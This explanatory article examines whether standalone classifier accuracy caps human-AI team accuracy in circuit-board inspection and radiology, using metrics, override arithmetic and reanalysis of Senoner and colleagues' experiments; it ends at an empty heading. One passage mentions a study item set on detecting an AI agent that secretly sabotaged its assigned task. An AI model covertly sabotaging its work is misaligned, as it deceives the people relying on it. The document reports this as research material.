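# Standalone AI accuracy as a benchmark for human-AI teams in defect detection and medical imaging

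## What is compared when a human-AI team is set against the algorithm alone?

Inspectors in electronics factories decide whether a circuit board has a defect, such as a missing or wrong component, and radiologists decide whether a scan shows disease. For both tasks, engineers can train an image classifier, a program that learns from labelled pictures to choose between the two answers for new ones. Developers usually report the classifier's standalone accuracy, which is how often it would be right if its answer were the final decision. When a person sees the classifier's output and then makes the decision, the accuracy of this assisted human, or human-AI team, may be higher or lower than the standalone figure. Researchers have measured team accuracy less often. According to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), most studies still evaluate algorithms in isolation.

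*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with nearly the same set-up, one in defect detection and one in medical imaging. Workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland judged 200 images of printed circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defective product. Radiologists judged 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one lung lesion. Everyone had 35 minutes and the help of a classifier.

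### From an image to a decision

A classifier of this kind outputs a score, and someone has to choose a threshold that turns the score into a decision. In the Siemens experiment, the quality score ran from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless), and the X-ray classifier used the same scale for lesions. Senoner and colleagues set the threshold at 90 in both experiments, so a board with a score of 85 still counted as suspect.

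The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of false positives and false negatives, and it can change while the classifier stays the same. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. In discussions among clinicians from several countries, acceptable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%.

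### Scoring the decisions

In a hypothetical example, a factory knows which 10 of 100 boards are defective and runs a classifier on all 100 at a fixed threshold.

| | Flagged as defective | Passed as sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly defective | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Truly sound | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Sensitivity, or the detection rate, is the share of defective boards that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound boards that it passes, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Raw accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here 8 plus 81 out of 100, or 89%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 85%. The same definitions apply in medicine, with "diseased" for "defective" and "healthy" for "sound".

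Raw accuracy can mislead when one kind of case is rare. An inspector who approved all 100 boards without looking would have a raw accuracy of 90%, one point better than the classifier, but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing. Approving every Siemens image would give a raw accuracy of 86%. Real readers can also score close to what they would get by always giving the same answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants classified medical images with and without AI. On the 27 images left after ambiguous ones were removed, their unassisted accuracy was 78.4%. The study's chart has a baseline at 77.8%, presumably the score for giving the more common answer every time (21 of 27).

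Balanced accuracy avoids this problem but gives the two error rates equal weight, so missing a tenth of the defective boards counts as much as rejecting a tenth of the sound ones. The Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) also weights them equally, and some developers set their threshold where that index is highest, as in the mammography system *MammoDiff*. Van Calster and colleagues object that sensitivity and specificity are almost never equally important in medicine, and argue that doctors should choose the threshold on medical grounds.

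An operating point is the pair of sensitivity and specificity values that results from one threshold. The classifier in the table operates at 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If the factory flagged boards more readily, it might catch 9 of the 10 defects and wrongly reject 18 sound boards, which would move the operating point to 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Balanced accuracy would stay at 85%, while raw accuracy would drop from 89% to 81%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity for every possible threshold.

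The area under that curve, the AUC or AUROC, condenses it into one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 means no ability to tell them apart and 1 means perfect separation. Because it depends only on the ranking of cases, it contains no information about any particular threshold. ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave that figure unchanged, although every patient would then fall far below the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. The AUC is also hard to use in comparisons with people, because an inspector who only approves or rejects has a single operating point and no curve. A like-for-like comparison therefore requires fixing the classifier's threshold too.

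All of these figures also require a correct answer for each case. A factory can often get this by testing the board, but in radiology it frequently has to come from other doctors. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) uses a reference answer that is positive if five expert radiologists give the finding an average probability above 50%.

### Three conditions and two comparisons

An experiment can measure the human alone, the AI alone and the assisted human. Collab-CXR, a public dataset of chest X-ray readings by 227 radiologists, contains all three. In its largest design, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each of four combinations of AI output and clinical history. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which studies how to combine radiologists with AI, leaves out the readings made with clinical histories. It uses the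 algorithm's probability, the radiologist's probability from the X-ray alone, and the radiologist's probability from the X-ray and the algorithm's output. Each of the two human conditions has 2,385 readings.

How an experiment sets up its conditions with and without AI affects what a difference between them means. Martin describes three designs within Collab-CXR. In the largest, each radiologist reads one set of cases with AI and a different set without it. In another, the same radiologist reads every case both ways, in separate sessions. A smaller one introduces the AI output on a second look at the same X-ray, so any improvement combines the effects of the AI and of looking twice. Some experiments leave out a condition. In the two by Senoner and colleagues, every participant had AI support, either a score alone or a score with a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the suspicious region). Their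 results can therefore show whether assisted people beat the algorithm, but not how much the algorithm helped them.

The comparison is harder to make outside experiments. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, observe that an organisation that has deployed a human-AI workflow records only the assisted outcome. To learn what the person would have decided unaided, someone has to redo the case without the AI, which takes expert time. Learning the AI's answer may mean running it again, which takes computing. Yet in their view the workflow is worth keeping only if it beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

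A person and a classifier can work together in several ways. In assistance, by far the most common arrangement, the person sees the classifier's output and makes the final decision. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistance from combination, where a formula merges separate predictions from the person and the classifier, and from delegation, where a rule sends each case to one or the other.

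### Augmentation and complementarity

With three scores in hand, one can compare the assisted human with the unassisted human, and with the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it human augmentation when the assisted human does better than the human alone. When the assisted human does better than the human alone and also better than the AI alone, they speak of synergy. Most of the literature calls this complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the condition in terms of error:

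error of team < min(error of human, error of AI)

The minimum makes the test stricter than augmentation, because the team has to beat whichever of the two is better.

In the invented factory, an inspector working alone catches 7 of the 10 defective boards and wrongly rejects 18 of the 90 sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. With the classifier's output on the screen, the inspector catches 8 and still rejects 18, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. This improvement is augmentation, and researchers who didn't test the classifier alone would report it as a success. But the classifier alone has a balanced accuracy of 85%, because it also catches 8 defects and wrongly rejects only 9 sound boards. The team wrongly rejects twice as many sound boards as the classifier without catching more defects.

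Real experiments also produce this pattern. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalyses a study in which 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, first unaided and then after seeing a simulated AI's output. The unaided radiologists were right in 76% of judgements, the AI in 80%, and the assisted radiologists in 77%. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, teams on average beat humans alone but not the better of the human or the AI alone.

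A team can also beat the algorithm without achieving complementarity, if the human alone does better than the team. A radiologist who scores 92% alone and 89% with help from a classifier that scores 85% has beaten the classifier but lost three points by consulting it. The result can also depend on the metric. If an assisted inspector in the invented factory caught 9 defects and wrongly rejected 14 sound boards, the balanced accuracy would be about 87%, above the classifier's 85%, but the raw accuracy would be 85%, below the classifier's 89%. Whether this team beat the algorithm depends on how many wrongly rejected boards a caught defect is worth.

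Researchers disagree about how much weight complementarity deserves. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) was early in arguing that it should be the goal. Previous studies had found that explaining an AI's predictions improved team performance, but in all of them the AI was significantly more accurate than both the person and the team. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that if the combination is no better than its parts, people would simply use the better of the two. They accept, however, that augmentation is a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

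Ferrario and colleagues are more sceptical of complementarity as a stand-alone standard. It is relative, so an unskilled person and a poor classifier can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It can be computed only once the correct answers are known, so an inspector cannot use it to decide whether to trust the score for the board in front of him. It also does not account for the size of the gain or the time and effort needed to achieve it. These are fair objections to using complementarity as the only criterion, though the first two also apply to some degree to ordinary accuracy figures.

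### What "ceiling" can mean

Discussions of human-AI teams often mention a ceiling on performance, and the word covers at least three different quantities.

The simplest benchmark is the AI's own score. Senoner and colleagues chart it as a dashed line across the participants' scores, at 95.6% balanced accuracy for the circuit boards and 82.2% for the X-rays, with a dotted line at 50% for random guessing. Martin also marks the AI-only scores with dashed lines. Such a line shows the result for only one of the three conditions, and participants can in principle score above it, although it can look like an upper bound.

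A second quantity is the perfect-selection limit, the accuracy a team would reach if it were right whenever the human or the AI, judging alone, was right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) refer to this limit when they describe a low "complementarity ceiling" in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On their mixed set of questions (about knowledge, long texts and deception, not images), the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and people were right where the AI was wrong on only another 8.9% of items, so the limit is about 78%. The limit is much higher for the knee scans. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, the radiologist or the AI was right in 1,465 of 1,548 judgements (95%), compared with 80% for the AI alone.

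The perfect-selection limit assumes that the team only chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. A person can occasionally do better by reconsidering and rejecting an answer that both had given. In one endoscopy study in the same reanalysis, doctors corrected a shared error in 245 of roughly 10,600 judgements.

Perfect selection also requires knowing who is right in each case, while the best statistical combination requires only probabilities. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a "rational benchmark" as the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the human's judgement and the AI's recommendation, knows how likely each is to be right in such circumstances, and follows the one more likely to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues use a related ideal, the probability of each answer given the human's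 judgement and the AI's output.

Suppose the classifier indicates a defect on ten boards where the inspector sees none. Three of the ten are defective, and no other information distinguishes them from the other seven. If both kinds of error count equally, the best statistical rule is to side with the inspector every time, which is right on seven boards. Perfect selection between the two judgments would be right on all ten.

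Guo and colleagues pair their benchmark with a "rational baseline", the score from always following the human or always following the AI, whichever is better on average. The difference between the two scores is the most that combining the human's and the AI's judgements could add. They suggest scoring teams on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the benchmark is 1, so a team achieves complementarity if it scores above 0. The assisted radiologists in the knee study would score below 0, since they reached 77% against the AI's 80%.

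## Does the algorithm's accuracy set a ceiling for the team?

In principle, the algorithm's accuracy does not set a ceiling for the team. An assisted inspector is more accurate than the classifier alone whenever the inspector corrects more errors than they introduce, which is possible at any standalone accuracy below 100%. As the classifier improves, the inspector has less room to improve on it, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to change by mistake.

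### Choosing between two answers

Suppose an inspector and a classifier judge the same 100 boards separately, with these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Human wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The AI scores 90 and the human 80, and they disagree on 22 boards. A team that always sided with whoever was right would score 96, the perfect-selection limit, and one that always sided with whoever was wrong would score 74. Following the AI in every disagreement gives 90, and tossing a coin gives 85 on average. The AI's score therefore falls within the team's possible range of 74 to 96, and the team's score depends on how it settles the 22 disagreements.

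A team that chooses between the AI's answer and the inspector's can gain at most six boards over the AI, the ones that only the inspector gets right. This gain can never exceed the AI's error rate, so a classifier with 99% accuracy leaves at most one percentage point to gain. The possible gain also depends on whether the AI and the inspector make their mistakes on the same boards. If their errors were unrelated, the inspector would be right on 80% of the AI's ten errors, as on boards in general, and the team's limit would be 98%. In the table the inspector is right on only six of the ten, so the boards the AI gets wrong are also harder than average for the inspector. If the inspector failed on all ten, the limit would be 90%, and the AI's accuracy would be a ceiling for the team.

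In practice, the limit can be hard to approach. On Xu and colleagues' mixed question set, the limit was about 78% and the AI alone scored 68.9%. They tried rules that sent each question to the AI or to the humans according to how confident each was, and the best result was 69.3%. The AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions the humans should answer.

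A less accurate human-AI pair can have more room to improve by combining answers. In one part of the same question set, the humans and the AI judged whether an AI agent had secretly sabotaged its assigned task. The AI was right on 57.8% of these items and the humans on 42.2%. Exactly one of the two was right on about 60% of the items, so the perfect-selection limit, the accuracy from always choosing the right answer when either has it, is near 80%. The humans tended to recognise kinds of fraud familiar from everyday life, while the AI detected small departures from the instructions, such as a wrong amount in a routine payment.

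Campagner and colleagues extend the four-cell table by also recording the final decision, which splits each cell in two. They call it corrective overriding when the person was right, the AI wrong and the final decision right, and detrimental overriding when the AI was right but the person stuck to a wrong answer. If the team never abandons an answer that both gave, it beats the AI exactly when corrective overriding is more frequent than detrimental overriding. For the team to beat the AI in the example, an inspector who keeps their answer on all six boards where only the human is right must switch to the AI's answer on at least 11 of the 16 where only the AI is right.

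Ferrario and colleagues note that when there are more than two possible answers, a team may also settle on one that neither the human nor the algorithm proposed. For instance, a radiologist might think of a third diagnosis only after comparing their first one with the algorithm's.

### How many correct outputs a person can afford to overrule

Often nobody records what the person would have decided without the AI. A simpler calculation needs only the AI's output, the final decision and the truth. In a yes/no task, overruling a wrong output always produces a right answer, and overruling a right one always produces a wrong answer. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the harmful override rate (the share of correct outputs that the person overrules) and *w* the useful override rate (the share of wrong outputs that the person overrules). Then

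team accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

The first term counts the correct outputs that the person leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong ones that the person reverses. The team beats the AI only if this sum is greater than *a*, which means

r < w(1 − a)/a

The table gives the break-even value of *r* for a person who catches half of the AI's errors (w = 0.5).

| AI accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct outputs per 1,000 cases | Break-even harmful override rate |
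|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 of 300 | 700 | 21% |
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 900 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 25 of 50 | 950 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 5 of 10 | 990 | 0.5% |

A person who corrects half of a classifier's errors can wrongly overrule a fifth of its correct outputs and still improve on its accuracy if the classifier is 70% accurate. If it is 99% accurate, the same person corrects only 5 errors in 1,000 outputs, so wrongly overruling 5 of the 990 correct outputs, or about 0.5%, cancels the benefit. Correcting all 10 errors would raise that limit only to about 1%.

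An inspector who corrects half of a classifier's errors and overrules 5% of its correct outputs would raise accuracy from 90% to 90.5% when working with a 90% accurate classifier, but lower it from 99% to about 94.6% when working with a 99% accurate one. The second team would still make fewer mistakes than the first, even though it does worse than its classifier alone. In practice, the inspector's two rates may also change with the classifier.

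Rearranging the inequality shows how selective the overrides have to be:

w/r > a/(1 − a)

For the team to be more accurate than the AI alone, more than half of the person's overrides must be right. This requires the person to overrule wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones, by a factor greater than the odds that the AI is right. Those odds are 2.3 for a 70% accurate classifier, 9 at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Random overrides of a 70% classifier would be right 30% of the time, so a moderate ability to spot its errors is enough. Random overrides of a 99% classifier would be right 1% of the time.

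The same identity applies separately to defective and sound boards, with sensitivity or specificity in place of *a*. This matters because overrides can raise one and lower the other. The classifier in the invented factory catches 8 of 10 defective boards and wrongly rejects 9 of 90 sound ones. Suppose an assisted inspector finds one of the two missed defects but dismisses two of the eight correct alarms. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. Suppose the inspector also clears six of the nine false alarms but rejects two of the 81 boards that the classifier rightly passed. Specificity rises from 90% to about 94%. Over all 100 boards, seven overrides help and four harm, so raw accuracy rises from 89% to 92%. But balanced accuracy falls from 85% to about 82%, and the factory ships three defective boards instead of the two it would have shipped with the classifier alone.

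### The best combination of two independent judges

The override formula describes what a person did with the AI's outputs, but not how good the decisions could have been. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, provides a way to calculate that limit under certain assumptions.

The theory treats a judge's impression of each board as a number, with higher values suggesting a defect. The values for sound boards form a bell curve, and those for defective boards form another further to the right. The judge calls a board defective if its value exceeds a threshold. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. If the threshold is halfway between the centres, the share of correct decisions is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below a point x standard deviations above its centre. A d′ of 0 gives 50% correct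 decisions, 2 gives 84%, 3 gives 93% and 4 gives 98%.

Now let the human have sensitivity *h* and the machine *m*, both measured as d′, and let their errors be independent. An ideal decision-maker takes a weighted sum of the two pieces of evidence, with each weight proportional to the judge's d′. The centres of the curves for this sum lie h² + m² apart, and its standard deviation is √(h² + m²). Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

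team d′ = √(h² + m²)

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, use this formula as the upper limit for two detectors that both pass on their full evidence. For a human with a d′ of 2, who is right 84% of the time alone, it gives these results:

| AI's d′ | AI alone | Best possible team | Gain in points | Share of AI errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
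| 2 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 8.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 96.4% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 98.7% | 1.0 | 44% |

The possible gain in accuracy falls from eight percentage points to one, though even the last team makes only slightly more than half as many errors as its AI. A human who is right 84% of the time can help an AI that is right 98% of the time because the ideal rule lets the human's evidence change the decision only on boards where the AI's evidence is close to the threshold.

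The formula also works from operating points. To calculate d′, one converts sensitivity and the false-alarm rate into positions on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. The classifier in the invented factory, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, has a d′ of about 2.1. The unassisted inspector, with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity, has a d′ of about 1.4. If their errors were independent, the best combination would have a d′ of about 2.5 and a balanced accuracy of about 90%, compared with 85% for the classifier alone and 75% for the inspector alone.

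This requires weighting the two judges correctly. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compare the optimal rule with one that weights both judges equally, which gives a team d′ of (h + m)/√2. Equal weighting loses almost no accuracy when the judges have similar d′, but the team's d′ exceeds *m* only if the human's is more than about 41% of the machine's. A human at 2 and an AI at 5 would reach 4.95 together, slightly worse than the AI alone. Bartlett and McCarley's participants performed well below what either rule would achieve.

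*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) tested equal weighting on real face-recognition judgements. It used data from 73 people, ranging from students to forensic examiners, who had rated whether 84 pairs of photographs showed the same person. The study averaged each rating with a neural network's similarity score, rescaled to the same range. The gain over the better of the two judges shrank as the gap in their accuracy grew. The average could still beat the machine alone when the person's AUC was up to 0.092 lower, such as 0.855 against the machine's 0.947. Most people further behind made the result worse than the machine alone. In the bell-curve model, those two AUCs correspond to d′ values of roughly 1.5 and 2.3, so the person needed about 65% of the machine's d′, well above the 41% that suffices for independent judges. Shared errors could explain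 the difference, though rescaling the scores may also contribute.

A formula can instead learn the weights from data. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) does this with logistic regression, using each judge's confidence. On very noisy photographs, where most of the machines outperformed the humans, adding a human to a team of one or more machines always improved its accuracy, so the algorithm's score was not a ceiling there. But a formula made the final decisions in both this study and the face-recognition one. The results therefore concern the information in human judgements, and do not show that a person looking at a screen would use that information as well as the formula did.

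The display also matters, because an AI that reports only "defective" or "sound" discards the difference between a borderline board and an obvious one. The ideal inspector then uses two thresholds, a lenient one after an alarm and a strict one otherwise. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which human and aid both have a d′ of 1 and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The unaided human should place the threshold 0.69 standard deviations below the midpoint between the curves. With the aid, the threshold should be 1.32 below the midpoint after an alarm and 0.31 above it when there is no alarm.

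Meyer and Kuchar find that the best result with such a yes/no aid is close to

team d′ = √(h² + m² − 0.3hm)

Two judges who each have a sensitivity of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, compared with 1.41 if they combined their full evidence. A human with a sensitivity of 1 and an aid with a sensitivity of 2 can reach about 2.06, compared with 2.24 with full evidence. The human and aid together could improve on the aid's 84% accuracy by less than one percentage point. Small deviations from the ideal thresholds wipe out that gain, and Meyer and Kuchar conclude that adding a person to a highly sensitive system can lower its performance.

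### When the human and the machine make the same mistakes

Independence is a generous assumption for two judges looking at the same picture. A smudge that resembles a solder fault may mislead both the inspector and the classifier. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, meaning the tendency of boards of the same true kind to look unusually suspicious, or unusually harmless, to both. The best possible combination then has

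d′² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm)/(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0 this is the earlier formula. It can also be written as

d′² = m² + (h − ρm)²/(1 − ρ²)

The second term is the human's contribution. The product ρm is the d′ the human would have by copying the machine's evidence with noise added, so the contribution depends on how far *h* is from ρm. When ρ = h/m, the term is zero and the team's d′ equals the machine's. For a given human, this happens at a lower correlation when the AI is better. A human with a d′ of 2 adds nothing to an AI with a d′ of 3 if their errors correlate at 0.67, and nothing to an AI with a d′ of 4 if they correlate at 0.5.

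Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, explain this boundary intuitively by modeling each judge's evidence as a set of equally informative cues. Suppose an inspector relies on four cues and a classifier on sixteen. Squared d′ is proportional to the number of cues, so h/m is 0.5. If the classifier also uses all four of the inspector's cues, the correlation between their errors is also 0.5, and the inspector adds no information. In this model, when each has a cue the other lacks, an ideal decision-maker who knows the overlap does strictly better with both sources than with either one. Kong and colleagues also model people who ignore the overlap and count shared evidence twice.

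If the correlation is higher than h/m, the formula again gives a gain, because the best rule assigns the human's evidence a negative weight and uses it to cancel noise that the two judges share. For a given AI score, the rule would treat the inspector's suspicion as a reason to pass the board. A statistical program could do this, but it is hardly a realistic instruction for an inspector.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated such correlations from an experiment in which 145 people and five neural networks sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, and about 0.7 between two people or between two networks. Even a moderate correlation of 0.4 considerably reduces how much a human can add. Under the two-category formula, a human at 2 could then raise an AI at 2 from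 84.1% to about 88.4%, and an AI at 3 from 93.3% to about 94.1%. For an AI at 4, the gain would be less than 0.1 percentage points.

Steyvers and colleagues also asked when a person paired with a network beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is harder than beating each judge alone. The mixed pair did so only within a fairly narrow range of differences in accuracy between the person and the network. In their calculations, the range widened when they set the correlation between person and network to zero, but it still had limits. The researchers therefore recommend AI advice that is accurate and as independent of human judgement as possible.

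### What the formulas assume

The formulas for d′ assume that the evidence follows bell curves with the same spread for sound and defective cases. This assumption often fails in medicine, since diseased patients may differ from one another more than healthy ones do. A single d′ then no longer describes a judge at every threshold, and a weighted sum is no longer the best rule. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* reports that weighted sums of several stomach-emptying measurements become less effective as the diseased and healthy groups differ more in their patterns of variation. The gain from combining measurements also shrank once they correlated at about 0.7 or more.

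The percentages assume an unbiased threshold, halfway between the two curves. Sensitivity and specificity are equal at that point, so each figure is both the raw and the balanced accuracy, whatever the share of defective boards. A factory that moves the threshold because missed defects are expensive will get different percentages from the same d′. When defects are rare, a threshold that favours calling boards sound can raise raw accuracy above the figures in the table, both for the AI alone and for the team.

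A more serious difficulty is that the ideal decision-maker knows *h*, *m* and ρ. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who does not know how closely the AI's signal tracks the truth and wants a rule that cannot do worse than ignoring the AI. Any new information in the signal would help someone with complete knowledge. This person can still be guaranteed an improvement if the signal has at least some minimum relation to the truth and the human's and AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If the errors may be positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better AI or a less reliable human, in proportion to the correlation. Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between human and language-model errors in data on forecasting and social science. They guarantee improvement only over the human alone, not over the AI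 alone.

Even with good confidence estimates, a team can do worse than its least accurate member. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider judges whose probabilities are calibrated, so that 70% of the boards they rate 70% likely to be defective are defective. They prove that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a yes or no will in some situations do worse than the least accurate judge, unless it practically always follows the same judge. Calibration guarantees how often each judge is right at a given level of confidence, but not which of them is right when they disagree. The ideal team still never does worse than its members, because it adapts its rule to the particular pair of judges. Peng and colleagues identify one arrangement that does have a guarantee, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct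 obvious errors. For an inspector working with a highly accurate classifier, that means keeping the harmful override rate close to zero, even if many of the classifier's less obvious errors go uncorrected.

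## Did assisted factory workers and radiologists beat the algorithm?

In the two experiments by Senoner and colleagues, factory workers who saw a heatmap did slightly better than the algorithm, while those who saw only its score did much worse. Radiologists with heatmaps also had higher balanced accuracy than the algorithm, but they made about twice as many mistakes on the same X-rays. Whether they beat it depends on how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional lesion detected.

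### How the experiments worked

The factory experiment ran from 29 June to 8 July 2021 at a Siemens plant in Zug. All 56 available workers of one shift took part, and the analysis covers 48 of them, with an average of 13.8 years' experience. They knew the products, and the screen resembled the one they used for regular inspections. For each board, a worker saw the photograph, a reference picture of a faultless board and the quality score, and then approved or rejected it. Workers were randomly assigned to see these either with or without a heatmap. After exclusions, 22 workers had no heatmap and 26 had one.

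The classifier had learned from 200 other photographs, all of faultless boards. It compared each new photograph with these and converted the similarity into a score. The heatmap coloured the places where the board differed most from a faultless one. This method needs no examples of defects, so it can flag kinds of defect that nobody has seen before.

For the medical experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.5 years in the job, judged X-rays online in February and March 2024. They could enlarge each image and had to say whether at least one lung lesion was visible. Sixty-one saw only the classifier's score, and 52 also saw a heatmap highlighting the regions that contributed most to the classifier's output. The classifier was a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The researchers chose the cutoff that gave the highest balanced accuracy on a separate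 set of X-rays, then rescaled the output so that this cutoff fell at 90.

Participants in both experiments read in the instructions that a score below 90 indicated a suspected defect or lesion and that the AI could make mistakes. The instructions did not include its error rate, so participants had to judge from the images how far to trust it. Neither experiment had an unassisted group, so the results cannot establish complementarity, in which a human-AI team outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. Senoner and colleagues omitted that group to have enough participants in the two groups they meant to compare.

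### The scores

The published paper and the earlier preprint give the same averages. The preprint's supplement also lists the classifier's errors, three false alarms and two misses on each test set. The averages and error counts together are enough to calculate specificity and raw accuracy for each group.

| | AI alone | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards: balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
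| Circuit boards: detection rate | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Circuit boards: specificity (calculated) | 98.3% | 95.2% | 99.6% |
| Circuit boards: raw accuracy (calculated) | 97.5% | 93.3% | 98.6% |
| X-rays: balanced accuracy | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays: detection rate | 71.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| X-rays: specificity (calculated) | 93.0% | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| X-rays: raw accuracy (calculated) | 90.0% | 70.9% | 79.0% |

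Heatmaps raised the factory workers' balanced accuracy on circuit boards by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the radiologists' on X-rays by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). They did not slow either group down. Workers took about 4.9 seconds per board with a heatmap and 5.0 without, and radiologists took 10.3 seconds per X-ray with a heatmap and 10.7 without. The time limit allowed radiologists 42 seconds per X-ray.

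With score-only support, factory workers and radiologists both had lower balanced accuracy than the algorithm. With heatmaps, both had higher balanced accuracy than the algorithm, the factory workers by 0.7 points and the radiologists by 1.6 points. But these two leads have different causes, and only the factory workers also had higher raw accuracy.

### Circuit boards: how a few overrides decided the result

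Senoner and colleagues report how often participants followed the AI when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. The AI made five errors in each test set, so these rates can be converted into an average number of images per person. The last column gives the harmful override rate at which each group would only have matched the AI.

| | AI errors corrected | Correct outputs overruled | Net change in correct decisions | Harmful override rate | Break-even rate |
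|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boards, score only | 4.3 of 5 | 12.7 of 195 | −8.4 | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Boards, with heatmap | 4.8 of 5 | 2.7 of 195 | +2.1 | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| X-rays, score only | 2.9 of 5 | 12.4 of 45 | −9.5 | 27.6% | 6.4% |
| X-rays, with heatmap | 2.5 of 5 | 8.1 of 45 | −5.5 | 17.9% | 5.6% |

Factory workers who saw only the AI's score were good at spotting its errors. They corrected 86.4% of them, compared with 96.9% for workers with heatmaps, a difference of about half a board per person. They did worse than the AI alone because each also overruled about 13 correct outputs, ten more than the heatmap group. Correcting all five errors would not have been enough, because they could still have overruled only 2.6% of the correct outputs without falling below the AI's accuracy.

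The heatmap group's harmful override rate of 1.4% was below its break-even rate of 2.5%, so its members classified about two more boards correctly than the AI. Their overrides were right 64% of the time, compared with 25% in the score-only group. A worker who sees only a low score has to search the whole board and may dismiss a correct alarm after finding nothing. A worker with a heatmap can look at the marked spot and compare it with the reference picture.

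The group beat the algorithm almost entirely by making fewer false rejections. The AI wrongly rejected 3 of the 172 defect-free boards, while the average worker with a heatmap wrongly rejected fewer than one. Both missed about 2 of the 28 defective boards, so the group did no better on the error that Senoner and colleagues consider more serious.

Workers with heatmaps detected defects at the same rate as the AI but missed different ones. They left only about 3% of the AI's errors uncorrected, so on average they must have found nearly both of the defects it missed. For the rates to be equal, they must also have dismissed nearly two of its 26 correct alarms. If they had accepted all 26, they would have caught almost every defective board. A factory could therefore gain more from rechecking dismissed alarms than from helping workers spot more of the defects the AI misses.

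Consistent with the group average, 19 of the 26 workers with heatmaps (73.1%) had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI. None of these 19 can have missed more than two defects, because a worker who missed three would have scored at most 94.6%, even with no false rejections.

Retellings of the result can easily omit the algorithm's own score. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), an experiment on explanations written by a language model, used *Explainable AI improves task performance* as source material. One of these explanations includes the rise in balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% and describes the heatmap as supporting human judgement rather than replacing it, but omits the 95.6% the classifier achieved alone. A reader would mistake the heatmap's benefit of nearly eight points for the benefit of human-AI collaboration, which improved on the algorithm by less than one point.

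### X-rays: more lesions, many more false alarms

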